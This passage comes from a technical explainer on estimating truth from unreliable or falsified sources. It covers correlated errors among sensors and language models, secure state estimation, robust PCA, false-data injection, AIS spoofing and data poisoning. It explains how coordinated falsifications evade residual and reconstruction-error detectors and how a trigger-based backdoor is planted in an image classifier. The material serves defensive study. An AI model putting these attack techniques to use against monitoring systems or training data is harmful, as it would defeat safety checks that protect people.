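where pᵢ is the accuracy of source i. A source that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Shaham and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for two states, the Dawid–Skene model is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine with one hidden unit. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that explains patterns in its inputs through hidden on–off units. Adding units and layers lets the network represent dependence between sources, such as a common feed. But someone still has to decide which hidden unit represents the water level and which represents the feed.

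Other neural versions also use the item the sources describe. Rodrigues and Pereira's *crowd layer*, from 2018, sits on top of an image classifier during training. The classifier estimates the label from the picture, and the extra layer converts that estimate into the label each annotator would probably give. Training adjusts both to match the annotators' actual labels, and engineers then remove the extra layer. The picture helps when annotators disagree, but if most of them make the same mistake about similar pictures, the classifier can learn it.

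### What several views have in common

Multi-view training uses agreement between sources to learn a representation, rather than to estimate how accurate each source is. One encoder receives camera images of the dam, another receives gauge readings, and training makes their outputs match as closely as possible. A condition on the spread of the outputs prevents collapse, in which the encoders give the same output for every input. The representation leaves out disturbances such as fog, which affects only the camera, but also real facts that only one view shows, such as a crack in the dam wall.

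An error shared by two views can make their outputs agree more while making each less accurate, so agreement alone can wrongly suggest that a system has improved. Suppose the level has a variance of 1, each view adds an independent error with variance 0.25, and each encoder outputs one number, its estimate of the level. The correlation between the outputs is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If both views also share an error with variance 0.25, that correlation rises to 1.25/1.5 = 0.83, but the correlation of each output with the true level falls from 0.89 to 0.82.

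### Many satellites in 64 numbers

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Google that summarizes a year of observations of each 10-metre square of the Earth's land surface in 64 numbers. Its training data contain more than 3 billion observations from nine gridded sources, including optical images, radar, weather, gravity and laser measurements of height, plus a text source.

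The encoder turns optical and radar images into 64 numbers. Decoders must use these numbers to reproduce the measurements of all the gridded sources, including those the encoder did not receive. The decoders also receive the date and each instrument's viewing geometry, so the 64 numbers can leave out these details. Unlike pure agreement training, reconstruction can keep a feature that only one instrument measures, if keeping it reduces the error enough.

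Brown and colleagues tested the representation on 15 mapping tasks. Its errors were on average 23.9% lower than the next-best method's with up to 300 labelled examples per class, and about 4% lower with one example per class. When they added the sources to training in groups, the results improved by less with each group and on some tasks levelled off before the last, as one would expect if later sources mostly repeat information from earlier ones.

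Independent tests found that AlphaEarth often matches conventional features where its users have local training data. For corn yields in US counties, *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.78 with AlphaEarth and 0.80 with conventional satellite and weather features. Models trained on the eastern Corn Belt and tested on the western part explained 66% of the variance in yields with the conventional features, but only 2% with AlphaEarth. The conventional set included monthly temperature and rainfall, so some of this gap may come from better weather data.

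In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness over a longer distance when they trained classifiers on fields in the United States and tested them in northern India. On a scale where 1 is perfect, classifiers using AlphaEarth scored 0.326, while those using simple curves fitted to each field's seasonal changes scored 0.493. Within the United States, though, only AlphaEarth distinguished patterns of crop rotation over several years.

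AlphaEarth did better at estimating *biomass*, the mass of living vegetation. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation*, Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026) combined it with a few other features, such as slope and location. The typical error was 50.8 tonnes per hectare, compared with 53.7 for the best model trained on conventional data. In some regions left out of training, the error was up to 25% lower.

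One possible reason is that the biomass labels came from GEDI, a laser instrument in space whose measurements AlphaEarth had also learned to reproduce. The team removed test points at AlphaEarth's training locations, but that doesn't remove errors GEDI makes everywhere. They therefore also compared the model with independent reference plots, where its error was 44.8 tonnes per hectare, about the same as the 45.8 of an existing European Space Agency map.

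*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) compares three land-cover maps from Morocco, each made from a different set of features. All three had an accuracy of 85% or 86%, but the one based on surface reflectance showed trees on 14.6% of the area and the one based on AlphaEarth showed them on 29.8%. At least one of these two maps is badly wrong about trees, and the overall accuracy doesn't show which.

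A representation built from many sensors can contain much repetition. Stewart, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings*, review an analysis in which 2 to 12 of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers were often enough to reach 98% of the full performance on a land-cover class. They also describe a comparison in which combining embeddings from different models beat the best single embedding on four of six tasks. Two of the models compared learned from images with known locations but need only a place's coordinates once trained. Stewart and colleagues write that such models can add spatial context.

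### Many dirty variables or a few clean ones

Engineers with a limited budget may have to choose between cleaning a few variables and collecting many uncleaned ones. Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026), in *From Garbage to Gold*, argue that collecting many error-filled variables can be better. In their three-layer model, a few hidden causes determine both the outcome and the true values of many measurable variables, and the database contains inaccurate copies of those values.

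Errors can therefore enter at two points. *Predictor error* is the difference between a variable's true value and the recorded one, and cleaning can remove it. *Structural uncertainty* is what would remain unknown about the hidden causes even if every recorded value were correct. Cleaning can't reduce it because the variables don't fully reveal the causes.

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the ground around the reservoir is saturated, because saturated ground makes floods more likely. Signs of saturation include the flow of a stream and the moisture at one spot in a field. Because of local differences, each sign matches the true condition only 80% of the time, even when it is recorded perfectly. Assume that saturated and unsaturated ground are equally common and that all errors are independent.

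If three signs each independently match the true condition 80% of the time and are recorded perfectly, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Cleaning the data cannot improve this. If 20% of the records are wrong, an uncleaned sign matches the true condition 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A majority vote of eleven such signs is about as accurate as a vote of the three clean ones, and a vote of 25 is right 97% of the time.

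Lee-St. John and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, adding ever more distinct variables eventually removes both kinds of uncertainty, while repeatedly measuring a fixed set leaves the structural part. Errors are still harmful, and the researchers agree that many clean variables would be best. In the example, 25 clean signs would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

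Lee-St. John and colleagues developed the theory to explain a result from Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. Over 66 months, a project there used hospital records to predict patients' first stroke or heart attack. It covered 588,105 patients and used several thousand variables, which a program selected and nobody cleaned by hand. They report that it performed significantly better than they would have expected from the traditional risk model. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the project also differed from the traditional model in its method and in learning from the hospital's own patients.

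The paper is a preprint submitted for review. Its main proofs assume two-valued variables, a fixed number of hidden causes and independent errors. The paper also derives limits for systematic errors and argues that flexible models can handle some violations of independence. Cleaning the outcome labels remains important in its account.

Checking whether a real database has the required structure is harder. One suggested method is to look for groups of strongly correlated variables, which a common hidden cause would produce, but systematic errors can produce such groups too. For example, a hospital device that adds the same error to several test results would make them look like several signs of one disease.

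### The limit on averaging

Suppose every gauge has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two gauges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With ρ = 0.2, no number of gauges can reduce the variance below 0.2σ². The table gives the typical error of the average when each gauge has a typical error of 10 cm.

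| Number of gauges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 5 | 4.5 cm | 6.0 cm | 7.7 cm |
| 20 | 2.2 cm | 4.9 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 100 | 1.0 cm | 4.6 cm | 7.1 cm |
| Unlimited | 0 cm | 4.5 cm | 7.1 cm |

If the errors of any two gauges have correlation ρ, then n gauges are as good as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so when ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of gauges is only as good as five independent ones.

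Adding a different kind of instrument is often better than adding more of the same kind. Suppose the operator has five pressure gauges with ρ = 0.2 and adds five acoustic gauges of the same quality. The acoustic gauges' errors are also correlated with one another, but not with those of the pressure gauges. The average of all ten has a typical error of 4.2 cm, which is lower than any number of pressure gauges alone could achieve. At Taum Sauk, another sensor in the same loose pipes would have had much the same bias as the others.

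In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the gauges' errors, not between their readings. Two perfect gauges have perfectly correlated readings because both follow the water level. To estimate ρ, the operator needs the true level on at least a sample of days. The sample has to include the conditions that cause shared errors, such as storms or power failures, or the estimate will be too low. Deliberate tampering can also give several gauges the same error, and past records may contain no example of it.

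For the "high" and "normal" reports, shared errors mainly make the operator too confident. With four "high" reports, one "normal" and an even prior, the probability of a high level was 98.5%. If three of the four "high" gauges repeat one feed, they count as a single report, which leaves two "high" reports against one "normal". The odds fall from 64:1 to 4:1, and the probability falls to 80%.

Even occasional sharing removes much of the benefit. Suppose the three gauges repeat the feed on a random half of days and are independent on the rest, and the operator can't tell which kind of day it is. All three report "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 if the level is high, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 if it is normal. Their three reports therefore multiply the odds of a high level by 6.3 rather than by 64, as they would if the gauges were always independent. The other two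 gauges cancel each other out, so the probability of a high level is 86%.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

People increasingly ask several language models the same question and trust the answer that most of them give. Whether this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

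Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing weak models with better ones can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

These rates measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong together, so they are not values of ρ. With only two possible answers, two wrong models always agree, even if their errors are independent.

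A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to the formula. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and each model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. If this were the true ρ, averaging all twenty would be equivalent to averaging only about 1.5 independent models. The true value may be lower, because any mistake in the human rating appears in every model's error.

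Shared mistakes also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the grader's company.

A majority vote helps less when the models voting make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

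The paper attributes the poor result to shared errors. Differences in skill may also explain part of it, since a simple vote gives the weakest model as much influence as the best. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

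## Recovering the state when some live readings are falsified

The formula for averaging gauges assumes that their errors have a fixed variance and correlation. An intruder who controls two of the five gauges can make them show any number, so the formula no longer bounds the error of the average. Whether the state can still be recovered depends on how many gauges the intruder controls.

### Counting false gauges

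Suppose readings that haven't been falsified are exact, and five gauges show a level, measured from the pump intake, of 10, 10, 10, 14 and 14 metres. If at most two readings are false, the level must be 10 metres, because a level of 14 would mean that three are false. With only four gauges, reading 10, 10, 14 and 14, either pair could be false, so no calculation can determine whether the level is 10 or 14 metres.

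In general, an operator can recover a level from N gauges, q of which are false, if N is greater than 2q. The operator doesn't need to work out which gauges are false, and can simply take the median of the readings. If three honest gauges read 10 metres and two false ones read 14, the median is 10 metres, while the average is 11.6. When the honest readings are noisy, an intruder can shift the median slightly. For example, if the honest gauges read 9.9, 10.0 and 10.2 and the false ones still read 14, the median is 10.2. False readings from a minority of gauges can't push the median above the highest honest reading, but they can move the average by any amount.

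The number q is an assumption, and the readings can't confirm it. If the three gauges that read 10 metres are false, the level is 14 metres and the vote gives the wrong answer. An intruder who breaks into a cable carrying the readings of three gauges controls all three, so counting the points where an intruder could break in is more useful than counting the gauges.

### The condition for several state variables

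Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this count to systems with many state variables. Their model of the readings at one moment is

x = Cs + e

The matrix C describes how each sensor responds to the state s. The vector e contains the falsification, which is zero for unaffected sensors and can be any number for up to q others. The intruder chooses which sensors to falsify but keeps the same ones throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when compromising another sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

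They prove that a program can correct any q false sensors if and only if every change in the state alters the readings of more than 2q sensors. In other words, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed.

To see why, suppose two states, s₁ and s₂, give different readings on only 2q sensors. Split these sensors into two groups of q. If the state is s₁, the intruder can falsify the first group to show what it would read under s₂. If the state is s₂, the intruder can falsify the second group to show what it would read under s₁. All the readings are the same in both cases, so no program can tell the two states apart. Conversely, if two states can each explain the same readings with at most q false sensors, their true readings differ on at most 2q sensors, which the condition rules out.

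Suppose a closed gate separates the reservoir's two arms, with three gauges in the north arm and two in the south. A change in the south arm alters only two readings. The condition then requires 2 > 2q, so the operator can't correct one false gauge, despite having five gauges in total.

Opening the gate helps because the condition counts any sensor that a change affects at any time during the record. Water flows between the arms, so a different level in the south soon changes the northern readings too. All five gauges now respond to every possible change, so the operator can correct two false gauges, the most that any system with five sensors allows. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit, although a system with separate parts, like the reservoir with its gate closed, may not. They also prove that waiting for more readings than there are state variables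 doesn't increase the number of correctable sensors.

To find the state, a program can look for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings. This corrects as many false sensors as any method can, but the search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A common shortcut minimizes the sum of the absolute differences between actual and predicted readings. For the five gauges, the sum is 8 at a level of 10 metres and 12 at 14 metres, so the shortcut returns 10 metres, the median.

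The shortcut can give the wrong state even when counting gives the right one. Suppose two correct gauges read 10 metres and a third, which reports in centimetres, falsely reads 1,400. Counting gives 10 metres, because that makes only one gauge false. The sum of the differences is 400 at 10 metres but only 8 at 14, so the shortcut picks 14 metres. Converting the third reading to metres solves the problem here. In general, the shortcut works only if no group of q sensors responds to any change in the state as strongly as all the others together.

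### Detecting without correcting

Detecting false readings takes fewer sensors than correcting them. False readings from up to q sensors go unnoticed only if they and the true readings together exactly match some other state. This can't happen if every change in the state alters the readings of more than q sensors, because at least one unfalsified sensor will then be inconsistent with the other state. With five gauges measuring one level, the operator can correct up to two false readings and detect up to four.

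After detecting a disagreement, the operator can list the *plausible states*, those that would explain the readings with at most q false sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how long this list can be. The list contains only the true state if the system passes the test with 2q sensors removed. If the system passes only with q removed, the list is finite but may have several entries. If the system fails with q removed, the list can be infinite.

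A short list of plausible states may be enough to act on. Suppose the four gauges read 10, 10, 14 and 14 metres, the reservoir overflows at 15 metres, and an hour of pumping adds 1.5 metres. Pumping is safe at 10 metres but not at 14, so the operator should stop the pumps. Tan and colleagues likewise accept only control actions that are safe for every plausible state. Making the list is slow because 9 false sensors among 20 could be any of 167,960 combinations. Their faster method calculates a bound that covers the whole list, which makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

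Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims that the state can be correctable even when most sensors are false, as long as the sensors left after removing q of them still determine it. The supporting theorem proves only that the true state is on the list of candidates. Liu acknowledges that a single correct entry can't be identified, and proposes looking for a value that appears more than once. If the true level is 10 and five gauges read 10, 10, 12, 14 and 17, the three false gauges disagree with one another, so only the true level appears twice. If the false gauges are coordinated and all read 14, the false value appears most often.

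### Separating structure from sparse corruption

A long record offers another way to find false readings, because the honest ones follow a pattern. Robust PCA writes a table of readings X, with one row per day and one column per gauge, as the sum of two tables, L and E. The table L has *low rank*, which means that a few patterns generate all of it. The table E contains the corruption and is *sparse*, so most of its entries are zero. The usual method minimizes

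‖L‖\* + λ‖E‖₁, subject to X = L + E

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* adds up the strengths of the patterns in L, and ‖E‖₁ adds up the absolute values in E. The weight λ is usually 1 divided by the square root of the table's longer side.

Suppose all five gauges read 1 metre above the usual level for five days, and an intruder changes one of the 25 entries from 1 to 9. λ is 1/√5, or 0.447. If L contains the true readings and E contains the extra 8 metres, the total is 5 + 0.447 × 8, or 8.6. Leaving the false entry in L raises the total to 13, because L then needs an extra pattern, so the program finds the right split.

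Now suppose the intruder changes the same gauge to 9 on all five days. The correct split has an objective value of 22.9, but leaving everything in L gives a lower value, 20.6, so the program leaves the false readings in L. This happens because a table in which one gauge always reads nine times as much as the others still has a single pattern. The method that corrected an isolated false reading therefore fails when one gauge is false every day. The median of each day's readings would still be correct.

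The recovery conditions exclude this case. As Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ0 Alternating Minimization*, Candès and colleagues proved that the minimum gives the true split with high probability if the patterns in L are not concentrated on a few rows or columns and no row or column contains too much corruption. Lyu and colleagues add that the penalty on E often makes the estimates of large corruptions too small. Since L and E must add up to X, whatever is missing from E stays in L. Their method instead penalizes the number of corrupted entries and limits the number of patterns.

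The model also represents corruption as an amount added to the true reading, but an intruder usually replaces the reading. In the first example, E contains 8, not the 9 that appeared on the screen. *Robust Principal Component Completion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates which entries were replaced and uses only the others to determine the low-rank part.

In *Library-Learning-Assisted Robust Principal Component Analysis for Denoising Severely Corrupted Flow Fields*, Koop, Scherl and Fukami (2026) corrupted between 0% and 90% of the entries in a simulated flow behind a wing and in a video of the flow behind a cylinder. They describe two ways the split can fail. Corruption can stay in L and contaminate the recovered flow, or real flow can move into E, leaving the recovered flow weakened or incomplete. Increasing λ keeps more of the real flow in L but also more of the corruption.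 At high corruption, standard robust PCA sometimes kept only one pattern, which could not represent the changing flow.

Koop and colleagues reduced both leaks by setting the number of patterns in advance and building them from a fixed library of mostly smooth shapes. Their method recovered the main flow patterns at corruption levels where the standard one failed. The method works only if the library can represent the real flow but represents the corruption poorly. They placed the corruption at random or, in some of the wing tests, where the flow changes sharply. An intruder could instead choose false data that the library represents well.

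### False readings that agree with one another

Liu, Ning and Reiter described such an attack on electric power grids in 2009. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from many meters and reject readings that differ too much from the values the estimate predicts. These differences are called *residuals*. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014), a review of later work, reports that this kind of check is vulnerable to coordinated false data.

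Suppose two streams flow into the reservoir through a shared pipe, with one meter on each stream and a third on the pipe. The true flows are 2 and 3 cubic metres per second, so the meters read (2, 3, 5). The third reading must equal the sum of the first two. If an intruder changes the readings to (3, 3, 6), every check based on this rule still passes.

Changing only the first meter gives (3, 3, 5), which breaks the rule. The operator knows that a reading is wrong but not which one, because the true readings could be (2, 3, 5), (3, 2, 5) or (3, 3, 6). The usual least-squares estimate spreads the disagreement evenly across the three meters and gives stream flows of 2.67 each, which matches none of these possibilities.

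The algebra is the same for any number of meters. Let ŝ be the least-squares estimate from the readings x, so the residual is x − Cŝ. If the intruder adds Cd to the readings, where d is any change in the state, the estimate becomes ŝ + d and the new residual is

(x + Cd) − C(ŝ + d) = x − Cŝ

The residual doesn't change, even if the readings are noisy. A stricter threshold would therefore reject more genuine readings without making this attack easier to detect. The intruder must control every meter that the change d affects, which was two of the three here. The condition for detection uses the same count.

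### Detectors that use reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on normal records can trigger an alarm when it reconstructs a new record with too large an error, ‖x − d(f(x))‖². The training data determines the limited set of records that the decoder can produce, so the error roughly measures how far a record lies from that set.

Suppose the learned set for the five gauges is the line on which all their readings are equal. If all five read 40 metres and an intruder raises one to 44, the network reconstructs every reading as 40.8, with a squared error of 12.8. If the intruder raises all five to 44, the error is zero, so the alarm misses the larger falsification even though it detects the smaller one. The attack of Liu, Ning and Reiter works the same way, but against the equation for the meters instead of a learned rule.

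A nonlinear network can learn a curved set of plausible records, but false records can lie in that set, just as they can in a linear one. For example, a recording of last month's normal readings contains only plausible records. Koop and colleagues had to avoid a similar problem in their cylinder video, where they replaced many entries with the same positive value. They left the constant pattern out of the library because the method could otherwise have included this corruption in the recovered flow.

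No choice of length for z solves this. A longer z enlarges the learned set, so more false records pass, while a shorter one excludes rare but real states. A detector trained on a year without floods may flag a true flood reading and accept a false reading that looks normal.

Published detection rates depend on which false data the testers tried. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, cites a learned detector for mobile phone networks that found between 62% and 99% of attacks, depending on how much the attackers had amplified the values. A sensitive enough detector could in principle find all of these forgeries. But Al-Eryani argues that if an attack makes two states produce identical measurements, more training data can't help any detector tell them apart.

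### Checking readings against the physics

False readings that agree with each other at one moment may conflict with what happens next. Suppose the meters falsely show an inflow of 6 cubic metres per second, and the operator releases 6 to keep the level steady. The true inflow is 5, so the reservoir loses 86,400 cubic metres a day. If its surface covers one square kilometre, the level falls by 8.6 cm a day. A gauge with a typical error of 10 cm might not reveal this on the first day, but after a week the level has fallen 60 cm. To hide the fall, the intruder would also have to falsify the level gauges.

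Dynamics help because they make more sensors respond to each change in the state. Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can sometimes increase the number of sensors that respond. In their example, a local controller receives the readings over a secure connection, while the control room receives them over a vulnerable one. They prove that if the controller can fully steer the system, it can make the state affect enough sensors for the control room to recover it even when just under half of all sensors are falsified, which is the limit. The controller keeps almost complete freedom in how quickly the system settles.

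*Watermarking*, a line of work begun by Mo and Sinopoli, tests whether the readings respond to a change that only the operator knows about. Suppose the operator secretly varies the pumping at random, so that each hour the level changes by 1 cm more or 1 cm less than it otherwise would. Other causes make the hourly change vary with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A program multiplies each observed change by +1 or −1, according to the secret choice, and averages the results. The average tends towards 1 cm if the readings are live and towards zero if they are a recording of old ones. After 400 hours its standard deviation is 0.25 cm, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

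As Al-Eryani points out, watermarking requires a monitor that can control part of the system, not just read measurements. It also misses some false readings. If an intruder subtracts one metre from every live reading, the readings still contain the secret changes and pass the test.

### What a safety monitor needs

In a preprint, Al-Eryani studies how falsified readings affect a common safety design. A learned controller runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the state approaches a dangerous limit. Earlier guarantees for this design assumed the monitor's estimate of the state is exact or has only random errors. But in a mobile phone network, many measurements come from phones, which an attacker can easily control.

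The main theorem resembles that of Fawzi and colleagues, but it concerns only the quantities that define safety. With noiseless measurements, the monitor can keep the system safe without interrupting it unnecessarily if and only if the remaining channels still determine these quantities after any 2q channels are removed. In the two-arm reservoir with its gate closed, the operator couldn't correct any false gauges. If only the north arm can overflow, its three gauges are enough to correct one false gauge. In Al-Eryani's example network, the monitor could tolerate one false channel when the full state had to be recovered, two when safety was defined by a limit on outages in each cell, and three when it was defined by a limit on the total load.

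When the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce identical measurements. Any monitor that relies on these measurements must then either interrupt the safe course or miss the unsafe one. Al-Eryani recommends interrupting whenever any plausible state is dangerous. This preserves safety, but an attacker who can bring the state near the limit can trigger an interruption at will.

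Adding a few trusted sensors can help much more than adding ordinary ones. If one exact level gauge is out of the intruder's reach, the operator can ignore the others, however many are false. In the example network, making three counters trustworthy raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six. The calculation assumes that no attacker can influence these counters.

These numbers are also sensitive to small errors in the model. The test counts a sensor as affected by a change in the state even if the effect is too small to measure. Al-Eryani found that an error of a fraction of a percent in the model could change the number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three. A nearly closed gate in the reservoir would cause the same problem. The equations would connect the two arms, but the northern gauges would barely respond to the southern level.

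Cryptographic checks don't solve the problem either, because a phone can deliberately create a bad connection and then report it accurately. The suspected warming of the Paris temperature sensor would be a similar case, because the sensor would have accurately measured a temperature that someone had manipulated.

### Ships that report their own positions

At sea, satellites can provide the physical check. Large ships must carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity and GPS position. A crew can switch the transponder off or make it send false positions. An outsider can also transmit fake GPS signals, which is known as *spoofing*, so that ships broadcast false positions without their crews knowing.

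Satellite radar detects ships by their reflections, whatever they broadcast. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues matched radar detections with the positions ships broadcast over AIS to find fishing vessels that weren't broadcasting. Between September 2019 and January 2020, these vessels accounted for about 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar and 10% in an area of the central Pacific.

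In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) applied the method to coastal waters around the world. They compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. Since a ship rarely broadcasts at the exact moment of an image, they used records of earlier voyages to calculate how likely it was to be at each location. They scored each possible match by combining this probability with the chance that the radar would detect the ship and how well its registered length agreed with its length in the image.

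Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, along with 21% to 30% of other vessels. Because of these gaps, Europe and Asia appeared to have similar amounts of fishing in AIS data alone, but Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels that the radar detected.

A vessel may be untracked without hiding, because many vessels don't have to carry AIS and some broadcast where satellites receive the signal poorly. Paolo and colleagues found that most of the untracked transport and energy vessels in Asia were in areas with poor reception.

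| Vessel length | Share that the radar detects |
| --- | --- |
| Over 50 m | More than 95% |
| 25 to 50 m | About 80% |
| 15 to 25 m | Falls steeply with length |
| Under 15 m | Misses most |

Paolo and colleagues estimated that at most about 2% of detections were false. They measured detection rates only on vessels that broadcast their positions, because they didn't know where the others were. The radar doesn't rely on AIS, but the neural network that separates fishing vessels from others does, because it was trained on vessel identities from AIS. The team expects it to mistake some fishing vessels for other types in places where nobody broadcasts, such as parts of Southeast Asia.

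The same detection rates limit how strongly a missing radar echo indicates a false position. Suppose one large ship in 1,000 falsifies its position, and the radar finds nothing where a certain ship claims to be. With a detection rate of 95%, the radar has a 5% chance of missing an honest ship, so the missing echo multiplies the odds of falsification by at most 20. This raises the probability of a false position to only about 2%. Three missing echoes could raise it to 89% if the radar's misses were independent. If the ship claims to be where another vessel is, the radar may still find an echo there. *Pairing AIS with RF* studies radio-frequency signals from ships as another possible check.

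GPS spoofing affects many ships at once, so a vote among neighboring ships would not help, and researchers look for impossible movements instead. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next position from its speed and direction. They flagged positions more than 5 km from the prediction, positions on land and speeds above 60 knots. An episode began when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were flagged. They then looked for places where many ships had episodes at the same time.

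They identified 31 persistent hotspots in about ten weeks of data from more than 367,000 vessels, and at least 22 of the hotspots had strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident. The same pattern had appeared there in January. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) also searched for cases where several ships' reported positions jumped together, and found recurring ones in areas such as the Baltic and the Black Sea. Some harmless errors passed their filters, including false jumps back to port, and they caution that AIS data alone can't definitively establish the cause.

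Both methods deliberately exclude anomalies that affect only one ship, so they do not cover a single crew that falsifies its own position. A slow falsification would also pass the test for impossible movement. If the reported position drifts away from the true one at one knot, it is 18.5 km wrong after ten hours without ever jumping 5 km. A radar image taken then would probably still show the ship in its true position.

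## Learning from training data that an attacker has altered

If enough crews had lied about their ships' identities in AIS broadcasts, the network that identifies fishing vessels in radar images would have learned the wrong distinction. The harm from poisoned data depends on how many records the attacker controls and on whether honest records bear on the same question.

### A fraction of arbitrary records

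The standard model of poisoned data is *ε-contamination*. An attacker inspects n honest records and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary ones. The learner receives the altered dataset and has to estimate some property of the honest records. It may know an upper limit on ε but not its exact value.

Even an average is hard to estimate when each record contains many numbers. Suppose the operator has hourly records from 100 instruments around the reservoir. Each instrument's honest readings vary around their own average, independently of the other instruments, and engineers have rescaled them to have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker controls 5% of the records and adds 1 to every reading in them. Nobody would notice this on any single instrument, because a reading one standard deviation above average is ordinary and the instrument's variance rises only from 1 to 1.05. But across all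 100 instruments, the changes move each altered record a distance of √100, or 10 units.

The mean of the records moves by 5% of that distance, or 0.5 units. The *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of each instrument separately, is hardly better. It moves by about 0.044 per instrument, or 0.44 units in total. As with the five gauges, its advantage is that extreme false readings can't move it much further, at most 0.066 per instrument. These small errors still add up as the number of instruments grows. With 10,000 instruments, the same attack would shift the mean by 5 units and the median by 4.4.

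The attack is easy to see in the direction in which all 100 readings rise together. Along this direction the honest records have a variance of 1, and the false ones lie D = 10 units higher on average. The variance of the mixture is

1 + ε(1 − ε)D² = 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75

Clean data would have a variance of about 1 in every direction. An attacker who controls few records has to move them far to shift the mean, and moving them far stretches the data. *Spectral filtering*, which Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses this to find them:

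1. Compute the mean of the remaining records and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would show, stop and report the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each record by the square of its distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove records at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and return to step 1.

In the example, the false records make up 5% of the data but contribute 4.56 of the 5.75 units of variance, or 79%. Each round therefore removes nearly four false records for every genuine one, on average. Given enough records, the error of the final mean doesn't grow with the number of instruments.

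The filter limits the damage but doesn't find every false record. With 10,000 hourly records from 100 instruments, chance alone produces a variance of about 1.21 in some direction, so the filter has to allow that much. An attacker who displaces 5% of the records by 1.4 units adds 0.09 to the variance in one direction, which the filter doesn't detect, and shifts the mean by 0.07.

Some error is unavoidable with any method. Suppose the true average of one instrument is either 0 or 0.13. The bell curves for these two cases overlap so much that an attacker who controls 5% of the data can make both cases produce exactly the same mixture. Any estimate will then be off by about 0.066 or more in one of the two cases, and a longer record doesn't reduce this minimum error.

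To use the filter, an operator also needs to know how unaltered data vary. For the five gauges, the variance along the direction in which they all rise together was 5.01, because the water level rises and falls. An attacker who shifts 5% of the records by 2 units in this direction raises the variance to 5.20. An operator who doesn't know the natural variance that precisely could easily attribute the difference to the weather.

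### Spectral signatures

Suppose a network learns to label camera pictures of the dam "safe" or "overfull". An attacker adds pictures to the training data in which the reservoir is overfull and the wall has a small painted mark, and labels them all "safe". The network learns a *backdoor*: it classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels any picture with the mark, which is the *trigger*, "safe".

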